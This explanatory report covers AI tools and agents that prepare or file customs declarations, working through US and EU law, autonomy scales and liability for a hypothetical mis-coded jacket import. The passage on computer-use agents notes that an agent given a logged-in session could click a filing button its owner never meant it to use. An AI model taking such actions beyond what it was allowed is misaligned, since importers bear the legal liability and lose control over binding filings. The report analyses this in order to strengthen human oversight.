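# Assistive and agentic AI in customs and trade compliance

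## What happens when goods are declared to customs?

To comply with customs law, firms moving goods across a border must describe them to the authorities, pay any duty owed and hold any permits required. Firms can now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work. Assistive AI analyses, suggests or drafts, while a person decides and acts. Agentic AI chooses and carries out several steps itself, which may include sending the paperwork to the government. Both are used to work on the customs declaration, the formal statement of what goods are, what they are worth and where they originate.

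In the United States, where a customs declaration is called an entry, the importer calculates the duty and the government checks it later. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) processed more than 2.8 million entry summaries in May 2025, covering goods worth over $276 billion, according to *CBP Sees Spike in Audits and Associated Collections*, a bulletin from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Under CBP's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption* (2026), even goods worth $800 or less need an entry unless they arrive by international post.

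### Importer, broker and authority

The importer of record is the person or firm legally responsible for an import. Under section 1484 of title 19 of the US Code (govinfo), only the owner or purchaser of the goods, or a licensed customs broker whom the owner, purchaser or consignee has designated, can fill this role. The importer of record or an agent certifies that each electronic filing is true to the best of that person's knowledge and belief, and the filing is then as binding as a signed paper document. Section 1485 (govinfo) also requires a declaration under oath about the purchase.

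A customs broker deals with customs on behalf of others and needs a licence to do so. The federal rules in eCFR's *Customs Brokers* exempt importers who act solely on their own account. The importer tends to know the product and the broker tends to know the tariff, so a good declaration depends on them sharing what they know.

CBP decides whether to release the goods, reviews the importer's code and value, fixes the final duty and audits some importers afterwards.

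From 5 January 2027, stricter rules will require a foreign importer either to pass validation under the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) or to file through a broker that has passed it, according to Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026). CTPAT is a CBP security programme whose officers visit the premises. If the foreign party neither owns nor buys the goods, that broker must itself become the importer of record. Brokers will also have to check company records to confirm that a client counts as a US importer. STAT Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026) reports that the Airforwarders Association wants CBP to wait until July 2027.

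### One consignment, from invoice to release

In a hypothetical example, a US clothing firm buys 1,000 jackets from a factory abroad at $50 each, for a total of $50,000. The correct duty rate is 14%, so the firm owes $7,000. It declares a code with a 4% rate and pays $2,000, which is $5,000 too little. Both rates are invented, and the sums leave out fees and any extra duty that depends on the country of origin.

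The paperwork starts with the factory, which issues a commercial invoice. The regulations in eCFR's *Entry of Merchandise* require the invoice to include a detailed description of the goods, quantities, the price of each item, the currency, freight and packing charges, the country of origin, and the name of an employee at the exporter who knows about the transaction. A packing list shows what each package holds. The carrier's bill of lading or air waybill is evidence that the holder has the right to make entry. The factory does not have to supply the US tariff code, which the importer or broker adds along with the rate of duty. The invented firm's 4% enters the paperwork at this step.

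US law splits the declaration into two filings. CBP uses the entry to decide whether to release the goods, and the importer must file it within 15 calendar days after they land. CBP uses the entry summary to assess duty and compile statistics. Under eCFR's *Time for filing or submission for preliminary review*, the importer has 10 working days after entry to file the summary and deposit the estimated duty, or can file everything at once.

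CBP may want to examine the goods first. It then has five days to decide whether to release or detain them, according to the law-book chapter *Clearing Customs*. If CBP releases the jackets, they can be on sale before the firm has paid its $2,000. Release does not settle the duty, and the regulations treat any release before the final calculation as conditional.

### Classification, value and origin

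For goods like the jackets, duty is value multiplied by rate. This is easy to calculate once the inputs are settled, but the importer first has to decide on a code, a value and a country of origin, and a competent person can reach a different answer from CBP's on any of them.

Tariff classification assigns goods a code that determines their duty rate. The first six digits come from the Harmonized System, an international nomenclature with 5,612 subheadings in its 2022 edition, and countries add their own digits. The US schedule uses ten digits and has more than 17,000 codes. Classifiers choose a code by applying six general rules in a fixed order, starting with the wording of the headings and the legal notes. One of the rules covers goods that appear to fit two headings.

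Small details can decide a product's code. The eCFR requires invoices to state details such as whether a freezer is the chest or upright type, whether a coated fabric is coated on one side or both, and whether an all-white T-shirt has a pocket. A clothing invoice must also give the percentage of each fibre by weight. If the factory's invoice lists the fibres correctly but the clothing firm picks a code for a jacket of another material, that mistake alone could produce the 4% rate. An importer in doubt can ask CBP for a binding ruling before the goods ship.

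The declared value usually starts from the transaction value, which the website PolicyRisk summarises as the price actually paid or payable for goods sold for export to the United States, adjusted for such things as commissions, royalties and assists. An assist is something the buyer provides towards production outside the invoice price, such as a mould or engineering work. If the clothing firm gave the factory $20,000 worth of cutting dies free of charge, part of that sum belongs in the value of the jackets. The share added to each shipment depends on how the firm spreads the cost, though CBP may prefer another method. Section 1487 of the same title, on govinfo, lets the importer add to or deduct from the invoice figure to reach what is "in his opinion" the true value.

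Origin is the country the law assigns to the goods, which may differ from the country that shipped them. When a factory in one country sews jackets from cloth woven in another, their origin depends on which rule applies, and the rules vary between countries and between trade agreements. In the US, importers owe additional duties on some Chinese goods under Section 301, a law on unfair foreign trade practices, while other Chinese goods are temporarily excluded. Newsroom America's *USTR Pushes Three Section 301 Deadlines Into 2027* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative extended those exclusions from 9 November 2026 to 9 January 2027. The duty therefore depends on the product code and the date as well as the origin.

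Executive Order 14411 of June 2026, in the Federal Register (2026), directs officials to prioritise cases of misclassification, undervaluation and illegal transshipment (sending goods through a third country to disguise their origin or avoid duty). CBP is also considering whether to require the export declarations and other papers that foreign exporters must file with their own customs authorities, according to Morgan Lewis' *CBP Seeks Broad Expansion of Importer Supply Chain Disclosure Requirements* (2026). With those papers, CBP could compare the factory's account of the jackets with the importer's. Today it has less information, and it can't tell from the entry alone whether an error was deliberate.

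### The months after filing

The duty an importer deposits is an estimate. CBP sets the actual amount through liquidation, which eCFR's *Liquidation of Duties* defines as the final computation of duties on an entry. This generally happens within 314 days of import, according to *Liquidation Overview* (2025), a guide from the broker Willson International. If CBP has noticed the wrong code by then, it bills the clothing firm for the missing $5,000, plus interest. CBP refunds importers that have paid too much, and disregards differences of less than $20. The importer has 180 days from liquidation to protest.

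If CBP has not liquidated an entry after one year, the entry counts as liquidated at the rate, value and quantity the importer asserted, unless CBP has extended the period or a statute or court order has suspended it. Extensions can bring the total to four years. Most entries do not come up again between the summary and liquidation, according to another broker's guide, GHY's *U.S. Customs Entry Process & Lifecycle*.

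An importer that finds its own mistake in time can replace the figures through a post-summary correction, an electronic procedure that CBP first announced as a test in 2011 (CBP, 2026). Once CBP has reviewed a correction and set the entry for the weekly liquidation cycle, the filer can amend the entry only through a protest, according to a CBP message to filers. The filer must keep every version of the summary for five years, according to ICPA's *ACE Post Summary Corrections User Guide* (2021).

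This slow timetable matters most when an importer repeats an error. Suppose the clothing firm brings in one identical shipment every working day and reuses the same code. After 40 weeks, or 280 days, it has made 200 entries and the shortfall is $1 million. The first entry is still about a month short of the 314-day mark, and the ordinary process may not yet have alerted the firm to the error.

CBP can also audit an importer's records. It completed 465 audits in fiscal year 2025 and collected $235.5 million from them, up from 417 audits and $117.67 million the year before, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP Updates Customs Enforcement Statistics*. In May 2025 alone, 67 audits identified $139 million in unpaid duties and fees, or about $2 million per audit. The odds that CBP will check a particular entry can't be calculated from those 67 audits and that month's 2.8 million entry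 summaries, because one audit can cover many entries and CBP has other ways of reviewing them. For the clothing firm, an audit could find all 200 errors at once, and CBP could charge penalties on top of the duty.

### Where software can do the work

Importers and brokers already file through software. A conventional product, such as the one described in Thomson Reuters' user manual *Entry Summary*, lets a person fill in the entry form, validate it and finalise it for the Automated Commercial Environment, CBP's electronic system. These steps don't require AI, but machine learning lets software take on more tasks. *Using AI for customs declarations*, a February 2026 article from the transport insurer TT Club, lists data entry, drafting the form, and cross-checking codes and values against invoices and packing lists.

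The invented shipment shows how one mistake can pass through each step.

| Step | What software can do | What happens to the jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the documents | Extract the description, quantity, price and origin | The software captures 1,000 jackets and $50,000 but misses the fibre content |
| Classification | Suggest a tariff code | It proposes the code with the 4% rate |
| Preparing the declaration | Draft the form, calculate the duty and compare the fields | It enters $2,000, and every field agrees with the others |
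| Filing | Send the data to CBP | CBP receives a complete entry that underpays by $5,000 |
| Correction | Draft or send new figures before liquidation | The error stays until a person or a program questions the code |

Validation does not help much with this kind of error, because 4% is the correct rate for the declared code, even though the code is wrong. To catch the error, a checker has to find out from the invoice or the factory what the jackets are made of.

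## What separates assistive AI from agentic AI?

Most definitions clearly distinguish a tool that suggests the 4% code to a clerk from an agent that prepares the jackets' entry and sends it to CBP. But many real products fall between the two, and definitions differ on how to classify them.

### How trade bodies and researchers define the terms

The UN's regional commission for Asia and the Pacific, ESCAP, separates tools that recommend from agents that act. ESCAP's *From AI to AI agents for trade facilitation* describes decision-support AI, another name for assistive AI, as helping officials to "classify, extract, score, explain or recommend". Generative AI can also summarise files, answer traders' questions and write drafts. AI agents combine models with memory, planning, rules and tools to "move a task toward completion". An agent could assemble a draft declaration, notice that a supporting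 document is missing, route the case between agencies and prepare a file for an officer to approve. It could also approve the file itself if its designers allowed that, so ESCAP's term "AI agents" covers both software that leaves the official decision to an officer and software that makes it.

In *Enabling AI for Trade Facilitation in the APEC Region* (2026), the United States committee of the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (US-PECC), a non-profit policy body, similarly distinguishes AI that "supports analysis" from AI that "supports action". The first category covers older machine-learning models, which score, classify, detect or predict, and generative AI, which interprets, compares and drafts. Agentic AI becomes relevant when a task needs a sequence of steps across several systems. The committee's examples include retrieving information, filling in the fields of a declaration, scheduling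 follow-up and escalating unresolved issues. "Action" here means work done in other systems, whether or not it binds anyone. None of the examples involves filing the declaration, and US-PECC holds that "agentic" should not mean legally autonomous.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what an agent is, but says that agents usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, to achieve a goal set by the user. Its examples include actions as simple as searching the web or creating a file.

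*A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports a stricter definition, used by a global bank whose innovation laboratory compared ten agent platforms. The bank requires an agentic system to work out and execute a sequence of actions by itself, and those actions must call on other systems and change their state. Software that searches past customs rulings and reports what it found could meet IMDA's description, but it fails the bank's because it does not change any records. If the same software then enters 1,000 jackets and $50,000 into the importer's filing program, it meets both definitions, even though CBP has not yet received anything.

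Ali and colleagues also put the idea in mathematical form. At each step *t*, the system receives an observation *o*, holds something in memory *m*, and returns an action *a*:

*a*ₜ = π(*o*ₜ, *m*ₜ; θ)

Here π is the system's policy, which determines its next action from what it has observed, and θ is the underlying model. The action can be a tool call, a message to a person or another agent, or a piece of text. A tool call can change something in another system, which text on a screen does not do. In the jacket example, the observation might be the invoice and the action a tariff search. The search result then becomes the next observation, and the cycle repeats. A simple classification tool instead runs once, returns a code as text and stops.

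In *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses "AI agent" for a single system that acts with some autonomy and "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods. The European Data Protection Supervisor makes much the same distinction. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that one system with tools and a goal already qualifies as agentic. The two terms can be used interchangeably for customs declarations, where the number of agents matters little because one agent with access to the filing system can submit a wrong entry as easily as five can.

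Osmond and Jego compared eleven regulatory and policy frameworks and found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Developers' definitions also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes one from OpenAI that focuses on the result, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and one from Anthropic that depends on whether language models direct their own processes and use of tools. This vagueness causes practical problems. In a user study the paper cites, some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

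### Who chooses, who files and who can stop it

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate matters as one. For any system that works on declarations, an importer can ask:

- Who chooses the steps? Someone or something has to decide whether to look up rulings, or to ask the factory about fibre content before picking a code. With assistive AI the clerk decides, with a fixed program the programmer decided long ago, and with agentic AI the software chooses as it goes.
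- Who takes the step with legal effect? For a US import this is mainly the filing, which is legally binding. Extracting, searching and drafting have no such effect.
- Can a person stop that step before it happens? This takes more than a button. The person has to learn of the filing in time and have the authority to block it. A post-summary correction does not count as stopping it, since CBP already has the entry.

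How freely software plans its work is independent of whether a person must approve its actions. An importer can let software plan freely but require a person to approve anything it sends to CBP. An importer can also run a program with fixed steps that files every night without human review.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions allow it to do, from its autonomy, which is the degree to which it can decide how to pursue its goal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) similarly distinguishes agency from autonomy. In the paper's example, an agent with only a calculator can run all day unsupervised, while an agent with many powerful tools may stop repeatedly for feedback, so the calculator agent has more autonomy even though it can do less.

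Software can file a customs entry only if its action-space includes access to the filing system, however freely it plans. That access is sometimes broader than the software's owner intended. IMDA describes computer-use agents, which operate a browser by clicking, scrolling and typing as a person would. If a firm gives such an agent a logged-in session to prepare drafts, the button that files them may be on the same screen, where the agent could click it.

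Agents' tools increasingly let them change things as well as read them. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 publicly posted agent tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which modify something outside the agent. Action tools' share of estimated use rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not observe whether anyone ran the tools. Two-thirds of the tools were for software development, so the trend is weak evidence of how many agents can reach a customs system.

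### Fixed scripts and drafting tools

Rule-based automation is older than either kind of AI and can look like an agent from the outside. Firms often buy it as robotic process automation, which *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) describes as executing predefined steps against relatively stable interfaces. A script might copy the price from each invoice into the entry form. If the factory moves the price to another part of the page, the script may fail or copy the wrong number because it has no step for that change. An agent could look for the price elsewhere, send the factory a question, or guess. This flexibility makes an agent more useful with messy documents but harder to predict.

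Generative AI that only drafts stops before the final action, which an agent can take. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of planning a trip, where generative AI can produce an itinerary, while agentic AI can also make the bookings and check them against the traveller's other plans. The customs equivalent of the itinerary is a completed declaration. Even with all the boxes filled and the duty calculated, it has no legal effect until a person or a system files it.

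Combining the two produces a system that the usual labels don't cover. Ali and colleagues distinguish a workflow, in which designers fix the order of steps and a model carries out some of them, from a system in which the model decides the order. Most of the business deployments they observed were workflows. A customs workflow might always read the invoice, get a tariff code from a model, put the code on the form, and file it. This workflow has no agent, because the software never chooses what to do next. The model only proposes a code, as an assistive tool would, but the code goes to CBP without anyone having seen it. A firm that asked only whether it uses agents would overlook this system, but could identify it by asking who files.

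People also use the word "agent" for systems that take little action. ESCAP reports that live deployments of agents are still extremely rare, especially across government agencies, and that those in use are mostly chatbots that give information or collect feedback. Under ESCAP's definitions, a chatbot that only answers traders' questions is closer to generative AI than to an agent. ESCAP's stronger examples are a proof of concept by Microsoft with the banks ANZ, HSBC and Lloyds, in which agents extracted, validated and transmitted trade data, and some early European platforms that check documents and prepare draft submissions.

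### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded the division of work between people and computers long before language models existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators could control undersea vehicles remotely with different degrees of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of autonomy levels with their ten-level scale and continues through the levels of driving automation to today's scales for AI agents.

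In the version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. The researchers also split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which can have its own level. An importer could, for instance, have software read all its invoices but keep filing entirely manual, and a single level for the whole product would not show that difference.

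Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intended it to operate without user involvement. Their scale has five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the user does | With the jackets |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The clerk asks for possible codes, picks one, fills in the form and files |
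| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The agent extracts the invoice data while the clerk works on the code |
| Consultant | Gives information and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks what the jackets are made of, then prepares the entry |
| Approver | Signs off consequential actions and resolves blockages | The agent picks the code, completes the entry and asks for a yes before filing |
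| Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | The agent files, and the clerk can read about it |

Whether the user acts as a consultant or an approver makes a big difference to whether a wrong tariff code is caught. Feng and colleagues illustrate the two roles with an agent that writes a report. The agent may ask a consultant what format they want, but it picks the format itself before asking an approver to confirm it. In customs, a consultant who is asked about fibre content will probably go and find out, while an approver sees a finished entry whose fields all agree and has no reason to think about fibre.

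These levels are a design choice, and Feng and colleagues stress that a highly capable agent can have low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. ARC uses the five roles in its risk classification. IMDA condenses them to four. At its lowest level, the agent proposes every action and a person reviews and approves each one.

Users can also move a product along the scale themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default needs a person's approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which fits a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Programmers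 can often test and undo a change before it does harm, so customs staff may not behave the same way. Still, the same software ran at different levels of autonomy depending on how people used it, so a broker can't tell a product's level from the brochure alone and has to check how its own staff have set it up.

Osmond and Jego reject the idea of a sliding scale. They argue that autonomy arises from a change of structure, when a model that answers once becomes a loop that reasons, acts, observes the result and repeats. They warn that if regulators reserve the word "agentic" for the top levels of a scale, they create a safe harbour for lower-level systems that already have the same loop and tools. This is a good objection to using a scale to decide what counts as an agent, but it is weaker against a scale of user roles, which measures how much say a person keeps. Anthropic's users gradually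 changed how much say they kept without altering the loop. An importer needs to know both whether the software runs such a loop and what role its staff keep.

### Four borderline cases

The following are the answers to the three questions for four cases that are hard to classify. In the second and third cases, the software is agentic only if it planned the work itself.

| Case | Who chooses the steps? | Who files? | Can a person stop it first? | Category |
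|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code suggestion that the clerk always accepts | The clerk | The clerk | Yes | Assistive AI |
| A draft that goes out unless someone objects within 30 minutes | The software | The software | Yes, for 30 minutes | Agentic AI |
| A batch of 500 entries approved with one click | The software | The software, once a person approves | Yes, before the click | Agentic AI |
| A fixed script that files without any AI | The programmer, in advance | The software | Only if someone built in a pause | Rule-based automation |

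A clerk who accepts every suggestion is using assistive AI, because the design leaves both the decision and the filing to a person, but in practice the tool may be making the decision. The acceptance rate alone can't show this, since a careful clerk with a perfect tool would also accept everything. The firm also needs to know how often the tool is wrong. If one suggestion in 20 is wrong, suggestions for 200 different products should include about ten wrong codes, and a clerk who rejected none of them missed them all. What "accept" does also matters. If it fills in one box, the clerk still has to complete and send the entry, but if it sends the entry, the clerk is approving a filing and the tool moves from level 4 to level 5 on the older scale.

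The 30-minute draft is misleadingly named, because it becomes a filing unless someone rejects it. The software takes the legal step, so the system is not assistive. It matches level 6 of the 1978 scale almost exactly but does not fit neatly into any of Feng and colleagues' roles. The person overseeing it is not an approver, because the filing goes ahead without their consent. They also have more control than an observer, who can only switch everything off, because they can reject a single entry. How useful this veto is depends on staffing. If 20 drafts arrive together, one clerk has 90 seconds for each. If they arrive after the office has closed, nobody is there to veto them, although the settings page still shows a veto.

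The batch of 500 has the opposite default, since nothing goes to CBP until a person clicks. That click is human approval, which the system needs before it may act. It doesn't show that human review, meaning an actual check of the contents, has taken place. At a minute per entry, review would take more than eight hours, and an approver who spends ten minutes on the batch has 1.2 seconds for each entry. A batch button makes it easy to fall into "meaningless rubber stamping", which Feng and colleagues list among the open problems at the approver level.

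Checking a sample is more likely to reveal an error repeated across many entries than one confined to a few. Suppose the approver opens 20 of the 500 entries at random. If all 500 repeat the wrong jacket code, causing a shortfall of $2.5 million, every entry in the sample contains the mistake and the approver has 20 chances to spot it. If only five entries are wrong, the chance that the sample includes any of them is less than one in five.

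The script can file entries but contains no AI, so the power to file can't define agentic AI. Taken literally, OpenAI's phrase about systems that independently accomplish tasks would include the script. IMDA also notes that software agents following deterministic rules have long existed, although its framework concentrates on agents built on generative AI. The script is rule-based automation because it chooses nothing. A mistake in it can still be expensive, because it would repeat the 4% code in every entry, but anyone who opened the script beforehand could have seen which code it would use.

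## Who is responsible when software files a false declaration?

If an AI agent files the clothing firm's 200 entries with the 4% code, the clothing firm still owes the missing $1 million. Any penalty falls on the firm or on other people and companies involved in the filings. Customs law in the United States and the European Union places its duties on persons, meaning people, companies and similar bodies, and software is none of these. Under US law, the size of the penalty depends on how careful the firm was, and using an agent changes the evidence of that care.

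### Reasonable care

American customs officers used to examine goods and work out the duty themselves. The Customs Modernization Act of 1993 gave that work to importers, as Great Lakes Customs Law's *Reasonable Care* explains. Importers got faster clearance and took on the risk of mistakes.

Section 1484 of the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* requires the importer of record to use reasonable care when it makes entry and when it declares the value, classification and rate of duty. It can do this itself or through a legal agent, such as a broker, that it has authorised in writing. Either the importer or its agent must be resident in the United States to receive court papers, so that there is somebody to sue. Electronic filings are admissible in court, so the clothing firm can't disown an entry by arguing that no employee typed it.

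People other than the importer can also be liable for a false declaration. Section 1592 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to bring in goods through a material false statement or omission that results from fraud, gross negligence or negligence. It expressly covers electronic data and applies to anyone who aids or abets the violation. Officers, employees and agents can be personally liable, according to Great Lakes Customs Law's *19 USC 1592 Customs Penalties*. In theory a software vendor could be too, though the importer would still owe the duty. A licensed broker that lets an AI agent file is separately required to supervise its work.

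### Penalties for a $1 million shortfall

The penalty depends first on the level of fault. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Customs penalties for fraud, negligence, and gross negligence* defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care and gross negligence as actual knowledge or wanton disregard, while fraud is deliberate. The firm says CBP treats most first-time classification and valuation errors as negligence unless it finds signs of greater awareness.

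Section 1592 caps the penalty at each level. The table applies the caps to the 200 jacket entries.

| Level of fault | Maximum penalty when the government loses duty | Maximum for the jackets | With the $1 million duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Twice the lost duty, or the goods' domestic value if that is lower | $2 million | $3 million |
| Gross negligence | Four times the lost duty, or the domestic value if that is lower | $4 million | $5 million |
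| Fraud | The domestic value | About $10 million or more | About $11 million or more |

The fraud figure is rough because the factory's invoices for the 200 shipments total $10 million, but domestic value is closer to what the goods would sell for in the United States, which is probably more. All these figures are maximums and exclude interest.

A false entry can bring a penalty even if it costs the government nothing. The cap is then 20% of the dutiable value for negligence and 40% for gross negligence. If the wrong code had carried the same 14% rate as the right one, the clothing firm would have paid all its duty but could still face a penalty of up to $2 million for negligence or $4 million for gross negligence. These amounts match the figures in the table only by coincidence.

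CBP can correct the duty at liquidation whether or not anyone was at fault. After liquidation, section 1592 requires CBP to recover duty lost through a violation, even without a penalty.

The firm can avoid most of the penalty by finding the error first. If it discloses the violation before CBP begins a formal investigation, or without knowing of one, and pays the missing duty on time, the maximum penalty for negligence or gross negligence falls to the interest on that duty. Under the statute, this interest runs from liquidation, which none of the 200 entries has reached after 40 weeks, so the penalty could be close to zero. For fraud, the maximum falls to the lost duty, which is $1 million here. An importer that lets an agent file therefore has a strong financial reason to keep checking past entries. It also needs to know when it found the problem, because it must prove that it did not know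 of an investigation.

### Fault when nobody looked at the entry

The burden of proof differs with the level of fault. The government must prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and it must prove every element of gross negligence. For negligence it only has to prove the false statement or omission, and the importer must then prove that negligence was not the cause. The importer's burden is awkward for a firm whose agent files alone, because no clerk can explain why the wrong code was picked. The firm has to show its care in other ways, such as how it tested the software, which goods it let the software handle and how often it checked the results.

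Clerical errors and mistakes of fact do not violate section 1592 unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct, and the "mere nonintentional repetition by an electronic system of an initial clerical error" is not such a pattern. This exception fits well when an employee mistypes one digit of a code and a script copies it into 200 entries.

The sentence on repeated clerical errors fits an AI agent less well. An agent that reads each invoice and picks a code is making 200 separate classifications, and a wrong classification is not obviously a clerical error. The firm could argue that the agent made a mistake of fact about what the jackets were made of. But the sentence on repetition mentions only clerical errors, and CBP could reply that 200 mistakes without a single check are a pattern of negligence. The owner of a simple script may therefore have a better defence than the owner of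 a more capable agent.

The same 200 entries could fall at any level of fault, depending on what people did before and after the filings. If the clothing firm tested the agent on its own products and sampled its entries every week but missed this error, it could argue that it was not negligent. If it switched the agent on and never checked its entries, it would struggle to prove reasonable care. If a clerk warned in the third week that the fibre content was missing and managers left the agent running, CBP could argue wanton disregard. If a manager knowingly told the agent to use a false code because the duty was lower, that would be fraud, even though no person handled the entries.

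The outcome is less clear if the only warning was in the agent's log and nobody read it. The law often treats what employees learn in their job as known to their employer, but software is not an employee, and section 1592 does not address the question. CBP might not need to settle it, because it could argue that a firm shows wanton disregard if it has a system that raises warnings and assigns nobody to read them.

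### Can reliance on an agent be reasonable care?

An importer might meet the reasonable care standard even if nobody read the entry its software filed. No customs statute or regulation defines reasonable care, and section 1484 does not require a person to read every entry. Importers already rely on other people's judgement. In its guidance on reasonable care, CBP asks whether an importer has consulted a customs expert, such as a broker or lawyer, and given that expert full information.

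Unlike an agent, a broker has passed an examination and can lose a licence, which weakens the argument an importer could make that a well-tested agent is much like an expert. The argument is also weaker if the agent never received the fibre percentages, because the importer should have supplied them.

A narrow rule on textile origin, available on govinfo, applies to importers that deal with foreign firms on an official list of named persons. These importers must take reasonable care that the documents, packaging and labels give the right origin, and they can't rely solely on information from the named firm. The rule does not mention software, but if the jacket factory were on the list, an agent that took the origin from the factory's invoice and checked nothing else would leave the clothing firm in breach.

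Thomson Reuters' *AI and reasonable care in trade compliance* (2026) gives a more confident answer. It advises users to keep the query, the AI's answer, the citations they reviewed and the determination they made. It says that a record showing a qualified professional validated the output satisfies reasonable care, but relying on an AI answer without validation does not. Thomson Reuters sells AI tools for trade compliance, and its opinion does not bind CBP or a court. Its advice also assumes that a person makes the determination, which doesn't happen when an agent files alone.

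In that case, the firm would need records of how it decided to let the agent file and how it kept watch afterwards. A useful audit trail would include:

- the documents the agent read for each entry, the codes it considered and the sources it used
- the versions of the model, tariff data and instructions in use that day
- the name of the person who authorised the agent to file, and any limits on goods or value
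- the results of tests before launch and of samples taken since
- each warning, with the name of the person who saw it and what that person did.

Similar records also matter in Australia, where TT Club says a customs broker might be able to defend a claim after an error by proving due diligence through robust systems, procedures and training. It says AI arguably increases the need for such proof, and warns that machine-learning models can make decisions hard to justify to customs authorities. Good records can also count against the firm, because the log that proves weekly sampling would also show that managers ignored the clerk's warning.

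### Who answers in the European Union?

In the EU, responsibility depends mainly on whose name the declaration is lodged in. The Union Customs Code of 2013, which still governs most imports, makes the person who lodges a declaration responsible for its accuracy and completeness. This also applies to a representative who lodges it for someone else. The declarant, meaning the person in whose name the declaration is lodged, owes the customs duty.

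Under direct representation, a broker acts in the importer's name, so the importer is the declarant and owes the duty. Under indirect representation, the broker acts in its own name on the importer's behalf, so the broker is the declarant and both owe the duty. If the clothing firm were French and its broker's AI agent filed the 200 entries, the broker could be liable for the whole shortfall under indirect representation, while the clothing firm would normally be liable under direct representation. Liability is the same whether a clerk or an AI agent sent the data, but a wrong software setting could put the wrong name on the declaration.

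The EU has since adopted a new code, Regulation 2026/2108, dated 16 September 2026 in EUR-Lex's *Regulation* (2026). Most of it will apply from September 2027. It keeps both kinds of representation but gives the importer more responsibility. Under the Council of the European Union's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), the importer is normally the person who has the power to decide that goods will enter the EU and has made that decision. There can be only one importer at a time. The importer must supply and keep the required information, and ensure that the duty is paid and that the goods meet other rules that customs enforces, such as product safety law.

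Purchasing software that orders jackets by itself would not become the importer, because the customs code defines a person as a human being, a company or an association with legal capacity. The firm that authorized the software to buy them would probably be the importer.

The reform matters most to brokers. An indirect representative will share all of the importer's duties if the importer is established in the EU, and will count as the importer if the importer is established elsewhere. The code also treats anyone who fails to state that they are acting as a representative as acting on their own behalf. A software company that lodged declarations for its customers without stating that it was their representative could therefore be responsible for those declarations.

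The EU will gradually phase out the customs declaration. Ordinary importers must lodge one until the end of February 2031. They can then choose between lodging a declaration and supplying data through a new EU Customs Data Hub, which they must use from March 2034. From July 2028, the code's references to the declarant will also cover the importer, so responsibility will depend less on who submits a form and more on who decided to import the goods.

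The strictest rules apply to online sales. Dirk Gotink, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, said the essential part of the reform was moving liability for the product from the consumer to the importer, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council decide to reform European Customs Code*. Platforms outside the EU will count as importers when they sell to EU customers. In the most serious cases, they could be fined up to 6% of the previous year's import value, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026). For other importers, penalties still depend largely on national law.

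### What a contract can shift

An importer may try to recover the cost from the company that sold it the agent, but business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees paid over some period. Suppose the clothing firm pays $60,000 a year and the cap is one year's fees. If CBP imposes the full $2 million penalty for negligence, the firm can recover at most 3% of it. The contract may also exclude fines altogether. The missing duty is even harder to recover, because the firm would have owed that $1 million if the agent had picked the right code. At most, the firm could claim for resulting losses, such as those from pricing the jackets too low.

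The question of whose act it is also arises in contract law when software makes a deal. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can enact. Under it, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. So if the clothing firm's agent mistakenly orders 10,000 jackets instead of 1,000, the order is the firm's. But the factory can't rely on the order if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the factory knew, or should have known, that the firm did not expect it.

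These rules do not settle what the clothing firm owes the government. Filing a customs entry is a duty under public law, and CBP is not a party to the software contract or the order for jackets. The firm and its vendor can agree on which of them bears a penalty, but CBP can still collect it from the firm. Attribution establishes only that the filing was the firm's act, and liability under section 1592 also depends on whether the firm was careless.

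Customs authorities have no standard way to check which company authorised an agent, or what the company allowed it to do, according to a case study in US-PECC's report. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which runs a system of identity codes for companies, proposes that companies issue their agents a digital credential linked to the company's code, which the agent would use to sign each transaction. The expected reductions in fraud and checking time are still projections. The credential would help to prove whose agent filed the declaration for the jackets, but the tariff code could still be wrong.

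### When Apple's screening software failed

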